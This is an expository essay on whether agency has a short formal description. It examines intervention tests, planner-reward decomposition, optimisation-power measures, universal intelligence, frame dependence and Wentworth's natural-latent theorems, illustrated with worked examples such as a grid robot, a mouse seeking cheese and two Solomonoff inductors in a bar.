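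Kenton and colleagues also object that a method that considers only a system's actual behaviour may classify a rock as an agent. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident.

The objection applies to the detector in the grid experiments, provided that "block the pipe" is on its list of goals. Suppose that a system has four possible outputs and gives the same one 25 times in the same situation. Under the formulas from those experiments, the device hypothesis gives this a probability of 1 in 3,276, because it spreads its probability over every mixture of habits. If that output is the only optimal one for one of four listed goals, the agent hypothesis gives it a probability of about 1 in 104. The odds are then about 31 to one that the system is an agent. A prior that favours short programs would instead classify the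 rock as a device, because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description in terms of goals. Giving constant behaviour more weight in the detector's prior would correct the mistake, but the designer would have to anticipate it.

A better reply is to observe the rock in pipes of different widths. A wider pipe would let water past it, so assuming the goal would give poor predictions. The compression test can use this variation if the record already contains enough of it. Otherwise someone has to change the pipe, and the test then depends on how the system responds to changes rather than on what it actually does. Kenton and colleagues base their definition on such changes, by asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

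### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to make any number of mistakes, but they treat the mistakes as random. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer who wants to know their goals also has to find out how they fall short of them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) asked whether a preference for simple explanations is enough to infer the goals and the mistakes together.

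Their observer knows the environment and the person's policy π, which specifies what the person does in every state. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, meaning that p(R) = π.

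Every reward function R belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner p that ignores its input and always returns π gives p(R) = π. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

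Impossibility results of this type usually go away once the observer prefers simple hypotheses. This one doesn't, for the following reasons:

1. From any pair that fits, a short program can compute π by applying p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than π.
2. From π, a short program can build a planner that always returns π and pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. It can also take a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and pair it with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both the greedy planner and its reward gives one more pair.
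3. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.
4. For any pair (p, R) that fits, the pair (−p, −R) fits too, where −p treats a reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cost only a few bits.

The zero-reward pair describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex. The greedy pair describes a perfectly rational person who at each moment wants only to do what they are about to do. For the grid robot, the reversed pair in step 4 describes a robot that wants to avoid the cell where it stops and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. The constants depend on the reference machine, and Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the result fails on a machine built to favour the right pair. In an ordinary programming language, the steps need little more than a loop, a comparison and a change of sign.

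They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair people would accept as correct is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include the exact strength of every bias and the reason an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and in the same person at different times. An observer would therefore need information that isn't in a person's policy to settle on one account of that person. If the accepted pair is more complex, a learner that weights hypotheses by program length would give the degenerate pairs much more weight.

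This is plausible for humans but needn't hold for simple systems. The shortest program for the grid robot's policy may well be a shortest-route planner plus a target cell. The degenerate pairs would then have no real advantage, since they must also contain the policy.

### Detecting an agent without knowing its goals

The result is a serious problem for a machine meant to infer what people want and then do it, because R and −R favour opposite actions. It matters less for detecting agents. A robot is an agent whether it wants to reach a cell and plans well or wants to avoid the cell and plans perversely, so a detector can classify it as an agent without determining which description is correct.

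The zero-reward pair is a more serious problem for detection. A rock's behaviour also splits into a planner that always returns "stay put" and a reward of zero. If any planner is allowed, every system has a planner-and-reward description about as short as its shortest description of any kind, so having one doesn't distinguish agents from rocks. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by fixing the planner in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong call such a choice a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as rational and observations alone can't determine it. They warn that assuming people act near-optimally with some noise is too strong, since someone who repeats the same mistake can lead to a wrong inference.

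The example of the eleven robots on the grid suggests a weaker assumption, that one planner must serve many systems and each system's goal must be short. This excludes a planner that always returns one robot's moves, because it cannot describe eleven robots with different goals. It also excludes the greedy planner, which can describe them but needs a reward function for each robot as long as that robot's table, 198 bits instead of 6.6. It doesn't exclude a reversed planner, because eleven reversed goals are as short as eleven ordinary ones.

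One could also look inside the system, which Mindermann and Armstrong's observer does not do. Many chess programs keep the routine that searches for moves separate from the function that scores positions. An engineer who finds this division in the code has good reason to reject the zero-reward pair. But the code doesn't determine the sign of the reward, because a routine that picks the lowest score could be pursuing low scores or failing to get high ones. Almost everyone would say it is pursuing low scores, but only because they assume that a system which reliably brings something about is trying to do so. The division is much harder to find in brains and trained networks, if it exists there at all.

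People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They hope that a few simple assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. This seems to conflict with their argument that judgements of rationality are full of arbitrary detail. The two claims are compatible if the details can come from other data, such as what people say about one another's choices, and the assumptions only determine how to use that data. But Mindermann and Armstrong don't estimate how many bits the assumptions would take, so their result leaves open whether a definition that also identifies an agent's goals could be short.

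### Compression inside the agent

Dennett and Orseau and colleagues have the observer do the compressing, whereas the brain researcher Giulio Ruffini puts the compression inside the agent. In *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025) define an algorithmic agent as an information-processing system with an objective function that exchanges signals with the world, infers and runs compressive models of it, plans, and acts to maximise the objective. In *Pattern, Persist*, Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) reduce this to a model, a value and a plan, and find all three in bacteria, brains and companies. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more of the world its model covers, the better the model does so, and the further the system can update it. By their definition a hurricane also has a model, though a crude and short-lived one.

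This definition and the observer's test can classify the same system differently. Suppose a robot plans, but its reward function is so intricate that stating it takes as many bits as listing the robot's moves. Assuming a goal then doesn't shorten the observer's description, yet the robot is an algorithmic agent. Conversely, assuming a goal makes AlphaGo's policy network easier to describe, but without a search the network doesn't obviously plan.

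Ruffini and Castaldo hold that any system which persists through disturbances must contain a model, a claim that goes back to the cybernetics of the 1970s. Ruffini (2026), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, supports it with a theorem about a world W and a regulator R, both of them programs, that together produce a record such as the temperature of a room over time. The gap Δ is the complexity of the record with the regulator switched off minus its complexity with the regulator on. The shared information M is the number of bits one saves by describing W and R together instead of separately. For any pair that explains the record,

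P(W, R | record) ≤ constant × 2^(M − Δ)

so every bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap halves this upper limit. Ruffini concludes that a regulator which makes the record much simpler very probably carries information about its world.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem does. Suppose a machine prints a million random bits when left alone and a million zeros while its switch is held down, and the regulator is a brick on the switch. The gap is nearly a million bits, but a program that holds down a switch is only a few bits long, so it can share hardly any information with the machine. The theorem is still correct. It gives this pair a tiny probability because, as Ruffini notes, the probability depends only on the record with the regulator on, and much simpler machines also print zeros. An observer who has also seen the random bits knows the machine isn't simple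 and has no reason to think the brick contains a model of it.

Ruffini is more cautious about agency. Another of his theorems allows an observer to describe a successful regulator as if it were trying to make the record simple. He presents this as a way of representing the regulator, not a claim about its mechanism, because the regulator need not compute any complexities and any deterministic regulator has a policy. His simple thermostat counts as a regulator, so it gets the same description. Like Dennett's agent, this "as-if" agent depends on an observer's description. Only the 2025 definition requires the system itself to model and plan.

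A detector for algorithmic agents would have to find the model, the objective and the planner in a raw description of the system. Finding a short program for the system's behaviour would not be enough because, as Ruffini and Castaldo point out in their paper on emergence, a short program for one record need not show which part of the program is a reusable model and which is specific to the case.

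The gap is also undefined until someone draws a boundary between regulator and world. Ruffini proposes trying many boundaries and identifying agents as the subsystems with the largest gap. Since K ignores running time, a program that tries them all can be short, even though a system with 100 components has 2^100 subsets. The program must also specify what "off" means for each subset. Ruffini sets the regulator's output to zero, which is easy with a thermostat wired to a heater. For a bacterium, "off" could mean removing the cell, killing it or stopping its chemistry, and each would leave a different record for comparison.

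## Definitions by cause and by physical effect, and what they presuppose

Switching a regulator off to see what changes is an experiment, and Kenton and colleagues define agency entirely in terms of experiments. By their definition, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock in the pipe.

### The intervention test

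The mouse that goes left or right (D) to look for cheese shows how the test works. The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right therefore succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

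and going left with probability 0.30.

The causal graph is D → X → U. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a "mechanism", a further variable that records how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter then takes these steps:

1. Vary one variable while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow to any variable that responds. If q drops to 0.1, going left succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will go left. This gives an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. Lowering p to 0.25 also makes the mouse switch, which gives an arrow from the ice's mechanism.
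2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the downstream effects of the variable that the experimenter manipulated. Nothing lies downstream of U, so the mouse still responds to the cheese. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice.
3. For the arrows that remain, cut the effects of the variable that responded. A mouse whose choice no longer affects its position has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, so this response disappears, as it should.
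4. Label D a decision and U the utility that it serves. X is only a means, because the mouse's response to the ice did not survive step 2.

The test classifies people well, since they usually change what they do when told that the consequences have changed. It has more trouble with systems that someone else has finished adjusting. Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because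 it no longer adapts.

They regard this as an insight about where simple agents get their goals. It is less convincing for a robot that a company trains, freezes and sells. The robot fails the test unless it can still learn, even if it gets around every obstacle its designers expected. The procedure also miscounts agents in some cases. For example, it merges a person and a robot assistant into a single agent when they share one utility.

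The instructions take fewer than forty lines of pseudocode, but they need a lot of input. Someone has to list the variables, specify how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism, and make sure that the system can learn about every change. The proof that the procedure works also assumes that agents always respond optimally. The search can also require many comparisons. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other 18 variables have 2^18 settings, so the simplest version may need nearly 100 million comparisons before it reaches the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist.

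The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. Without correctness, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is its utility. Kenton and colleagues consider all three answers reasonable and conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame.

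### Targets, basins and recovery

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition that doesn't require separating the agent from its surroundings. It applies to a whole physical system, including both the thing that optimises and the thing it works on. The whole is an optimising system if it tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and still does so after a disturbance.

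One of Flint's examples is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program corrects the new value and reaches the same answer. Similarly, builders who find that a wall has disappeared overnight put up another one. Billiard balls don't behave like this, because moving one while they are in motion changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back water that has escaped, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

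A ball in a valley satisfies the definition because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, and does so again if someone pushes it back up. Flint accepts this result and calls the ball a weak case of optimisation. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the valley with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance. As a definition of an agent, however, this includes far too many systems. According to *Defining optimization*, most attempts to define optimisation count any system with an attractor, a set of states towards which it settles, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising.

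Flint suggests another property, retargetability, that might separate the robot from the ball. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, whereas generally no microscopic change to the valley would do that. This helps, but a marble run with a lever is also easy to retarget, since moving the lever slightly sends every marble into a different bin, and nobody would call the marble run an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that it isn't clear how retargetability would identify the decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

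To apply the definition, someone must specify the space of configurations, a way of measuring the size of sets within it, the disturbances that count, and a time limit (since every sealed system eventually runs down). The choice of space can change the answer. For example, a metal bar that is hot at one end settles to a uniform temperature. If we describe the bar by its temperature at each point, a huge basin shrinks to a single profile for each amount of heat. If we describe it by the positions and speeds of its atoms, the basin doesn't shrink, because the known laws of motion are reversible and two different arrangements of atoms in a sealed system never evolve into the same one. The same is true of the ball. Friction turns its energy into heat, but the motion of the molecules still contains information about where the ball started, so the target is small only in a description that omits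 this information.

A modeller can also make a system look like a powerful optimiser by adding variables. If the modeller adds 1,000 binary variables that the dynamics reset to zero at every step, the basin becomes 2^1000 times larger while the target set stays the same size.

### Optimisation power, and the cost of naming the goal

Yudkowsky's approach starts from the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he asks how likely it is that a random draw from the possible outcomes would turn out at least as well as the actual one, according to some order of preference. If there are finitely many outcomes and all are equally likely, the optimisation power of an outcome x is

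OP(x) = −log2 (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and the second best of eight gives 2 bits. The measure suits cases where an observer can predict the result but not the steps. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, and Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns but knows where they will end up. If a car that turned at random would reach the airport once in a million drives, the friend's driving has about 20 bits of optimisation power.

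The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* takes a set of outcomes, an order of preference and a baseline probability for each outcome. Readers raised several difficulties in the comments. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads scores at most one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. A string of 10 million identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits, since only two such strings exist. A pleasant music recording of the same length is much harder to produce but scores less, because many more strings would qualify. Yudkowsky answered that the identical bits seem easy only because we can see at once how to write a program for them, and that someone trying strings at random would find the music first. He thinks impressiveness is a different quantity, to be built from optimisation power.

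A more serious problem for an agent detector is that an observer can choose the preferences after seeing the outcome. Suppose a stone rolls downhill and stops on one of a billion equally likely patches of ground. An observer who then ranks that patch above all others can credit the stone with about 30 bits.

AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy deals with this by subtracting the complexity of the goal. Her measure compares a policy π with policies drawn at random, and uses whichever utility function U gives the highest score:

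g(π) = max over U of [ −log2 Pr(a random policy does at least as well as π on U) − K(U) ]

Naming one patch out of a billion usually takes about 30 bits, so the same idea reduces the stone's score to roughly zero. The robot on the 10 by 10 grid keeps most of its score. If the baseline picks one of four moves at random for each cell, the share of policies that take a shortest route from everywhere is

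(1/4)^18 × (2/4)^81 = 2^−117

because 18 cells have one best move and 81 have two. Naming the goal takes 6.6 bits, plus a constant for saying what kind of goal it is. So the robot scores about 110 bits, the same figure as the earlier limit on the planner's length, except that here the planner's length does not count against the robot.

With this baseline, however, a robot with a jammed steering column scores even higher. If it tries to go left from all 100 cells, only one policy in 2^200 matches it, and "always go left" is a very short goal. A baseline that favours short programs would correct this, because it would often produce "always go left" by chance. But it would also sometimes produce the planner together with the right goal. If the planner is C bits long, the probability of this is about 2^−(C + 6.6) or more, so the goal-seeking robot can score at most about C bits after the subtraction.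 Orseau and colleagues' universal version has a similar upper limit. Kosoy's subtraction therefore prevents observers from inventing goals after the fact, but the result still depends on the baseline.

### Performance in every environment

Legg and Hutter measure how well a policy performs across all environments instead of how well it achieved one result. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

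Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. The weights favour simple environments, as in Solomonoff induction. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason that animal researchers do, which is that nobody can explain the task to the subject. They acknowledge the drawback that a poor score may mean the subject could not solve the task or only that it never learned what the task was.

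The measure ranks a flexible learner above a program that presses the same button forever, as it should, but it undervalues specialists. If describing a game of chess with its opponent takes 5,000 bits, perfect play in that environment adds at most 2^−5000 to the score. A chess program that is useless at everything else would score close to the button-presser, though many people would sooner call the chess program an agent. The button-presser scores above zero because some environments give rewards whatever it does, so a detector would need a threshold.

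Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that could also serve as a practical test. Their formula fits on one line, but K is uncomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms, so a program can at best produce estimates of unknown accuracy. A short formula gives an upper bound on K(agent) only if some program can compute the answers it defines.

A programmer could cut the sum off at some program length and limit the running time. Programs of 30 bits may be too short to describe any interesting environment, but there are already about a billion of them, and each extra ten bits multiplies the number by about a thousand. The programmer would have to sample from them, choose a reference machine, and decide how long each trial lasts, and all of these choices affect the score. If the reference machine's shortest program is an environment that rewards doing nothing, a rock could get one of the highest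 scores. The formula also takes the rock's inputs and outputs as given.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They adopt four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and argue that each requires a choice that facts about the system don't determine.

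| Condition | What the frame has to supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is an individual | A boundary | A person who uses a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it |
| It is the source of its actions | A set of causal variables | Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent with one set and none with another |
| It has a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees |
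| It adapts its behaviour to its inputs | A list of the changes that count as adapting | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy never changes |

If a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, an engineer may draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this choice can change the optimal policy. For goals, they rely on the fact that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's result. They conclude that agency depends on a frame because each of its conditions does. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

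The argument shows that a detector needs these four inputs, but it doesn't show that the verdict changes with every reasonable choice of them. A single condition can depend on the frame even if the combination of all four does not. Perhaps a person satisfies all four conditions in almost every sensible frame, and a rock satisfies them all in none. The person with the stick is an agent wherever one draws the boundary, and all three models of the thermometer represent the same fact, that somebody adjusted one thing to bring about another.

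Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying there is more than one option. We can divide the solar system into parts in many ways, but dividing it into a sun and planets lets us predict eclipses much better than most. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to choose frames, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing are defensible.

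### Can a short rule choose the frame?

Once someone supplies a frame, the remaining detector may well be short. A program that chose the frame by itself would give

K(agent) ≤ K(detector that is given a frame) + K(rule for choosing frames) + O(1)

Estimates of a few hundred bits for agency usually cover only the first term.

There is a good case that the second term contains most of the complexity. People who test these definitions start from bodies, rooms and pipes, which their eyes and brains have already picked out. If nobody can state how they do this, a person has to supply the frame each time. Picking one boundary in a system of 100 components can take up to 100 bits, and the next system can take another 100, so these bits can't be shared across many cases as the description of a planner can. Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables also suggests that the second term is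 complex. Some of it is formal, such as the rule that the values of a variable should be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but they also advise choosing variables for aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with". A rule that had to include human concerns could be very long.

However, a short program can try every frame up to some length, as Ruffini proposed for boundaries. It could keep the frame in which assuming a goal saves the most bits, after subtracting the frame's length, much as Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal. The subtraction would exclude the most contrived frames, such as a codebook that translates the vibrations of a rock into the moves of a chess master. The codebook would have to list the moves, so it would take about as many bits as it saved. We would also count the length of this selection rule only once, however many systems we applied it to,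 and the rule could be a few hundred bits long without contradicting Abel and colleagues' argument.

The weakness of this reply is that it depends on the rule maximising the right quantity. A rule that maximised the shrinkage from basin to target might select a computer that only clears its memory, since clearing a million bits reduces 2^1,000,000 possible states to one. The frame is easy to describe, so subtracting its description length wouldn't help, and neither would banning imaginary variables, because the memory is real. A rule that maximised how much assuming a goal shortens the description would need a restriction on mechanical descriptions, for the same reasons as other compression-based detectors. It might also select a company rather than its employees, or a person without their left hand rather than the whole person.

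So frame dependence doesn't rule out a short description of agency, but it means supporters have to provide more. A complete proposal would start from raw descriptions, include a rule for choosing frames, and classify thermostats, trees and frozen policies as people do. None of the definitions above does this. The supporters' position would be stronger if the structure of the world led learners with different senses and different programming languages to the same frames.

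## When two learners must share a concept: natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect that kind of agreement. In the usual statement, found in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, it combines three claims:

1. Compact summaries exist. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
2. Many learners use them. A wide variety of minds and machines come to reason with approximately the same summaries.
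3. They match human concepts. The summaries are the objects and categories that people ordinarily think and talk about.

Any of these claims could be true without the next. A compact summary might exist but be too hard for any learner to find, and machines might all settle on summaries that people have never used.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split the second claim further. Learners could share one small set of abstractions but each learn a different part of it, so an AI's concepts would still be foreign to us. The set could also be a continuum. One learner might track a gear's rotation speed and another a weighted sum of its speed and temperature, with every other weighting equally available. The hypothesis is useful only if the abstractions are discrete and general learners can pick up any of them, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from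 a few examples.

### Information that survives at a distance

John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who developed the hypothesis, starts by observing that people usually abstract a chunk of the world by summarising the information about it that is relevant "far away". For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The motion of each hair on the cat also has effects, but noise swamps them before they reach the mouse.

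The standard example is the temperature of a gas, such as a known amount of air in a sealed box that has settled to a uniform temperature. A cubic millimetre of this air contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules. Collisions soon scramble their individual movements, so in practice these don't help predict the air at the other end of the box, but the temperature does, because it is the same everywhere. The speeds of the molecules in any cubic millimetre determine it to about one part in 200 million. A somewhat cleverer learner than us would not find a better quantity to use, because it could improve on the temperature only by simulating the molecules one by one, from a starting state that it cannot measure precisely enough.

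Wentworth's telephone theorem, an early result, makes part of this precise. It concerns a chain of variables in which each affects only the next, as in the children's game where players whisper a message along a line. The information that later variables carry about the first can never increase along the chain. Since it cannot fall below zero, it must level off, and the information that remains is then passed on without loss. In the limit, this information consists of quantities that are exactly equal at different points in the chain. Chan and colleagues wrote out a formal proof, but objected that the theorem applies only in the limit, whereas the abstractions people care about are useful at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but is lost in the noise in another galaxy.

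### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoid this problem by replacing distance with two conditions that apply to a finite number of observations. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations X1, …, Xn but may explain them with different latents. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observations are independent of one another once we know Λ:

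P(X1, …, Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × … × P(Xn | Λ)

It satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from any one of the observations alone, so that there are functions f1, …, fn with

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) = … = fn(Xn)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. If the observations are well-separated chunks of the gas, temperature qualifies to a very good approximation. We can measure it from any chunk, and once we know it, we learn nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of another. "Whether the gas is above 20 degrees" is redundant but doesn't mediate, because two chunks at 35 degrees have more in common than both being above 20. The temperature together with the exact position of one molecule mediates but isn't redundant, because we can learn that position from only one chunk.

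Both conditions have approximate forms, with errors measured in bits. For two observations, the mediation error is the information they still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | Xi), the average number of bits someone who knows Xi still needs to specify Λ.

### What the conditions guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's basic theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. The proof is short when there are two observations and the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ can be worked out from either one alone.

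1. Given Λ, the observations are independent, so anything computed from X1 is independent of anything computed from X2.
2. We can compute Λ′ from X1, and we can also compute it from X2. Given Λ, it is therefore independent of itself.
3. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ fixes the value of Λ′.

With errors ε_med and ε_red, the conclusion becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observations must then determine each other. If Alice and Bob each find one, they have found the same information in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

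A further theorem shows that Alice can't get this guarantee any other way. Suppose her latent mediates between X1 and X2, and she wants it to be a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, or he could use X2 for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

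The guarantee is limited, because Bob's latent can determine Alice's without Bob ever using her concept. If Bob memorises the position and speed of every molecule in one chunk of gas, the temperature is a function of what he knows, but he may never have computed it. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect real learners to use the shared concept. A learner that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a learner that has to cope with missing inputs will tend to track what it can recover from any of its inputs. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem showed that any kind of training or selection produces learners that use these abstractions. The 2025 paper gives only intuitive arguments for this step, so the second claim of the hypothesis still rests on experiments.

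### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error bound with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them with no error. Someone who has seen the first batch knows its median exactly, and someone who has seen only the second batch can guess the first batch's median with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines that median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

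The figure of 0.058 comes almost entirely from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6 per cent of coins are too close to one half for one batch to predict the majority in the other. Each of those coins contributes up to one bit of uncertainty.

The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. By a rough calculation, the two batches share 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. The bias accounts for all of them, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. One compromise is to record only which tenth of the range the bias falls in, which takes 3.3 bits. Someone who has seen one batch would have about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about which tenth it is, and knowing the tenth would leave about 1 bit of dependence between the batches. If Alice and Bob both had latents with errors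 of that size, the theorem would allow up to 1.6 of Alice's 3.3 bits to be missing from Bob's.

More data reduces the possible loss only as a share of the total. With a million flips in each batch, Alice and Bob could divide the range about thirty times more finely with the same errors, and the possible loss would be 1.6 bits out of 8.3. Approximate natural latents therefore give a strong guarantee only when each observation carries a lot of information, as a chunk of gas does.

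### Two Solomonoff inductors in a bar

An earlier version of the theorem, from 2024, uses program lengths instead of probabilities, which brings it closer to questions about K. It comes with a story about two ideal learners who both use Solomonoff induction. One is a customer in a bar abroad, who points at an unfamiliar drink on someone's table and orders the same. The other is the bartender, who checks by pointing to a picture on the menu, and then serves a drink that matches what the customer expected. One example was enough for them to understand each other, even though nothing in the definition of Solomonoff induction requires them to sort drinks in the same way. The customer might have sorted them by colour and the bartender by alcohol content.

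Let each drink that both learners can see be a string of bits x1, …, xn. Apart from small logarithmic terms, the two conditions on a string Λ become:

Mediation: K(Λ) + K(x1 | Λ) + … + K(xn | Λ) ≤ K(x1, …, xn) + ε

Redundancy: K(Λ) + K(xi | Λ) ≤ K(xi) + ε for every i

Mediation requires that describing Λ first, and then each string with its help, is about as short as any description of the whole collection. Information that is useful for more than one string therefore has to be in Λ, or the description would repeat it. Redundancy requires that starting with Λ is also no waste when describing a single string, so Λ can contain only what is useful for every string. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

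K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x1, …, xn))

where ε′ is the error for Λ′. If both strings satisfy both conditions, a short program converts either of them into the other.

For example, take four strings of 1,000 bits that have 200 bits in common and are otherwise random. Describing them separately takes 4,000 bits. Describing the common part once and then the four remainders takes 200 + 4 × 800 = 3,400 bits. The table shows what happens if a learner stores too little or too much in Λ.

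| What Λ contains | All four strings | String 1 alone | Each of the others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 shared bits | 3,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only 150 of the shared bits | 3,550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The 200 shared bits and 50 bits private to string 1 | 3,400 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Dropping 50 shared bits makes the joint description 150 bits longer, because those bits must then be given four times instead of once. Adding 50 private bits doesn't lengthen the joint description, but they don't help describe the other three strings. Only the 200 shared bits satisfy both conditions. A second learner could store these bits in reverse order or with every bit flipped, and a very short program would undo the change.

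Suppose a menu of eight drinks falls into three groups. Drinks in the same group share a natural latent, and drinks in different groups have no information in common. The customer and the bartender will find the same groups, because two drinks belong together exactly when they share information. When the customer points at the seventh drink, the bartender makes a new one by combining the latent for its group with new random detail, and the result also fits the customer's latent for that group. The two learners can disagree about a few drinks, since any two drinks from a group are enough to determine its latent.

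Real drinks from different groups have a lot in common because they are all liquids in glasses. The proposed remedy is to measure every description length conditional on background knowledge, so that what the learners already know about drinks in general doesn't count. This works only if the customer and the bartender have the same background knowledge, or at least know which parts of it they share.

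### A shared concept can be very long

The theorem limits K(Λ′ | Λ), the length of the shortest program that translates one learner's latent into the other's, but it doesn't limit K(Λ). If the four strings were each 10 million bits long and had 2 million bits in common, the two learners' latents would still determine each other, and each latent would be 2 million bits long. An exact natural latent contains just the information that any two of the observations have in common, so its size depends on the world. For large random groups of dogs, the natural latent would be the general properties of dogs, including most of what dog genomes have in common. A dog genome is about 2.4 billion letters long, or nearly 5 billion bits before compression. People can evidently use the concept of a dog without knowing most of the information in the latent. They treat dogs as alike in many respects that nobody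 has told them about.

A latent's value is also different from the rule that computes it. The answer to "is this a dog?" is at most one bit, but a program that computes it from a photograph may be extremely long. K(agent) is the length of such a rule. Temperature is an unusually favourable example because its rule is also short, little more than an average over the molecules. The 2025 theorems guarantee that Alice and Bob can translate each other's values, however long the rules that compute them.

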